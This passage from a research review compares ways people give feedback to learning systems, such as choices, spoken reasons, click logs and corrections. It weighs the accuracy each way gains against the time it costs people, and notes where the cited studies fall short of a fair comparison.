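| Examples given to the model | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
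|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Choices and a log of clicks and reading | 45.7% | 49.2% |

The reasons helped a little, but going from one example to four raised accuracy by 5.6 points on harmlessness and 2.8 on helpfulness, averaged over all kinds of example. In the time it takes to explain one choice, a person could make about five more. At first, making more choices seems a better use of that time for harmlessness, while for helpfulness explanations and extra choices are close. Beyond four examples, adding more barely raised accuracy, so explanations may be worth the time at that point. This is only a rough estimate, because He and colleagues didn't compare the two for equal amounts of time.

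The log took people no extra time, but it made predictions worse. Chang and colleagues got a different result with mouse movements, possibly because they had summarised the movements into measures such as how far someone had read, whereas He and colleagues gave the model the raw events.

These results suggest that the relative effort of giving a richer signal depends on how long it takes to judge the attempt. Someone who has spent seven minutes judging two long answers can highlight the faults with very little extra effort. The owner of a prosthetic hand can judge a grasp in about a second, so adding a ten-second explanation makes that lesson take several times as long. To be worth the extra time, the explanation would have to apply to many later grasps, like "hold anything heavy from below" rather than "not like that".

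A machine can take this effort into account. Jeon and colleagues point out that it could subtract a measure of the effort each kind of feedback takes from the information it expects to gain. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) presents a robot learner that chooses among demonstrations, preferences and corrections, and lets the designer specify how much effort each one takes. The designer still has to find out how much effort that is for the people who will use the robot.

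### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would allow equal teaching time for each channel and compare the channels as the number of possible outcomes grows. The learners would start with the same knowledge and see the same things apart from the feedback, and the people teaching through each channel would have the same expertise. None of the main comparisons meets all these conditions.

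| Comparison | Human time | Knowledge | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeriah and colleagues: button or face | Equal episodes, not minutes | The agents saw different things | Varied |
| Song and colleagues: reward or critiques | No people took part | The critic was a much larger model | Not varied |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: comparisons or written instructions | Not equal | The reward method had also learned from other users | Not varied |
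| Metz and colleagues: six kinds of feedback | No people took part | Same learner, different simulated teachers | Not varied |
| CH-Wang and colleagues: choices or marked passages | Nearly equal | Same starting model | Not varied |

Robot studies with real people often give each method the same number of signals instead. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot that learned from all three kinds of feedback came closer to what people wanted than the alternatives after the same number of physical interactions. This is better evidence for combining channels than Metz and colleagues' simulations. But the robots also used different learning algorithms, and a demonstration counts as one interaction, as does a small push, however long each takes.

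CH-Wang and colleagues come closest to a fair test, and the richer channel did better. But the language model may have improved its answers partly because it had a chance to rewrite them, regardless of what people had marked. Having the model find the faults itself would show how much the human marks contributed, but the researchers haven't tried this. They also used only one kind of task, so their results don't show whether the advantage grows with the number of possible outcomes.
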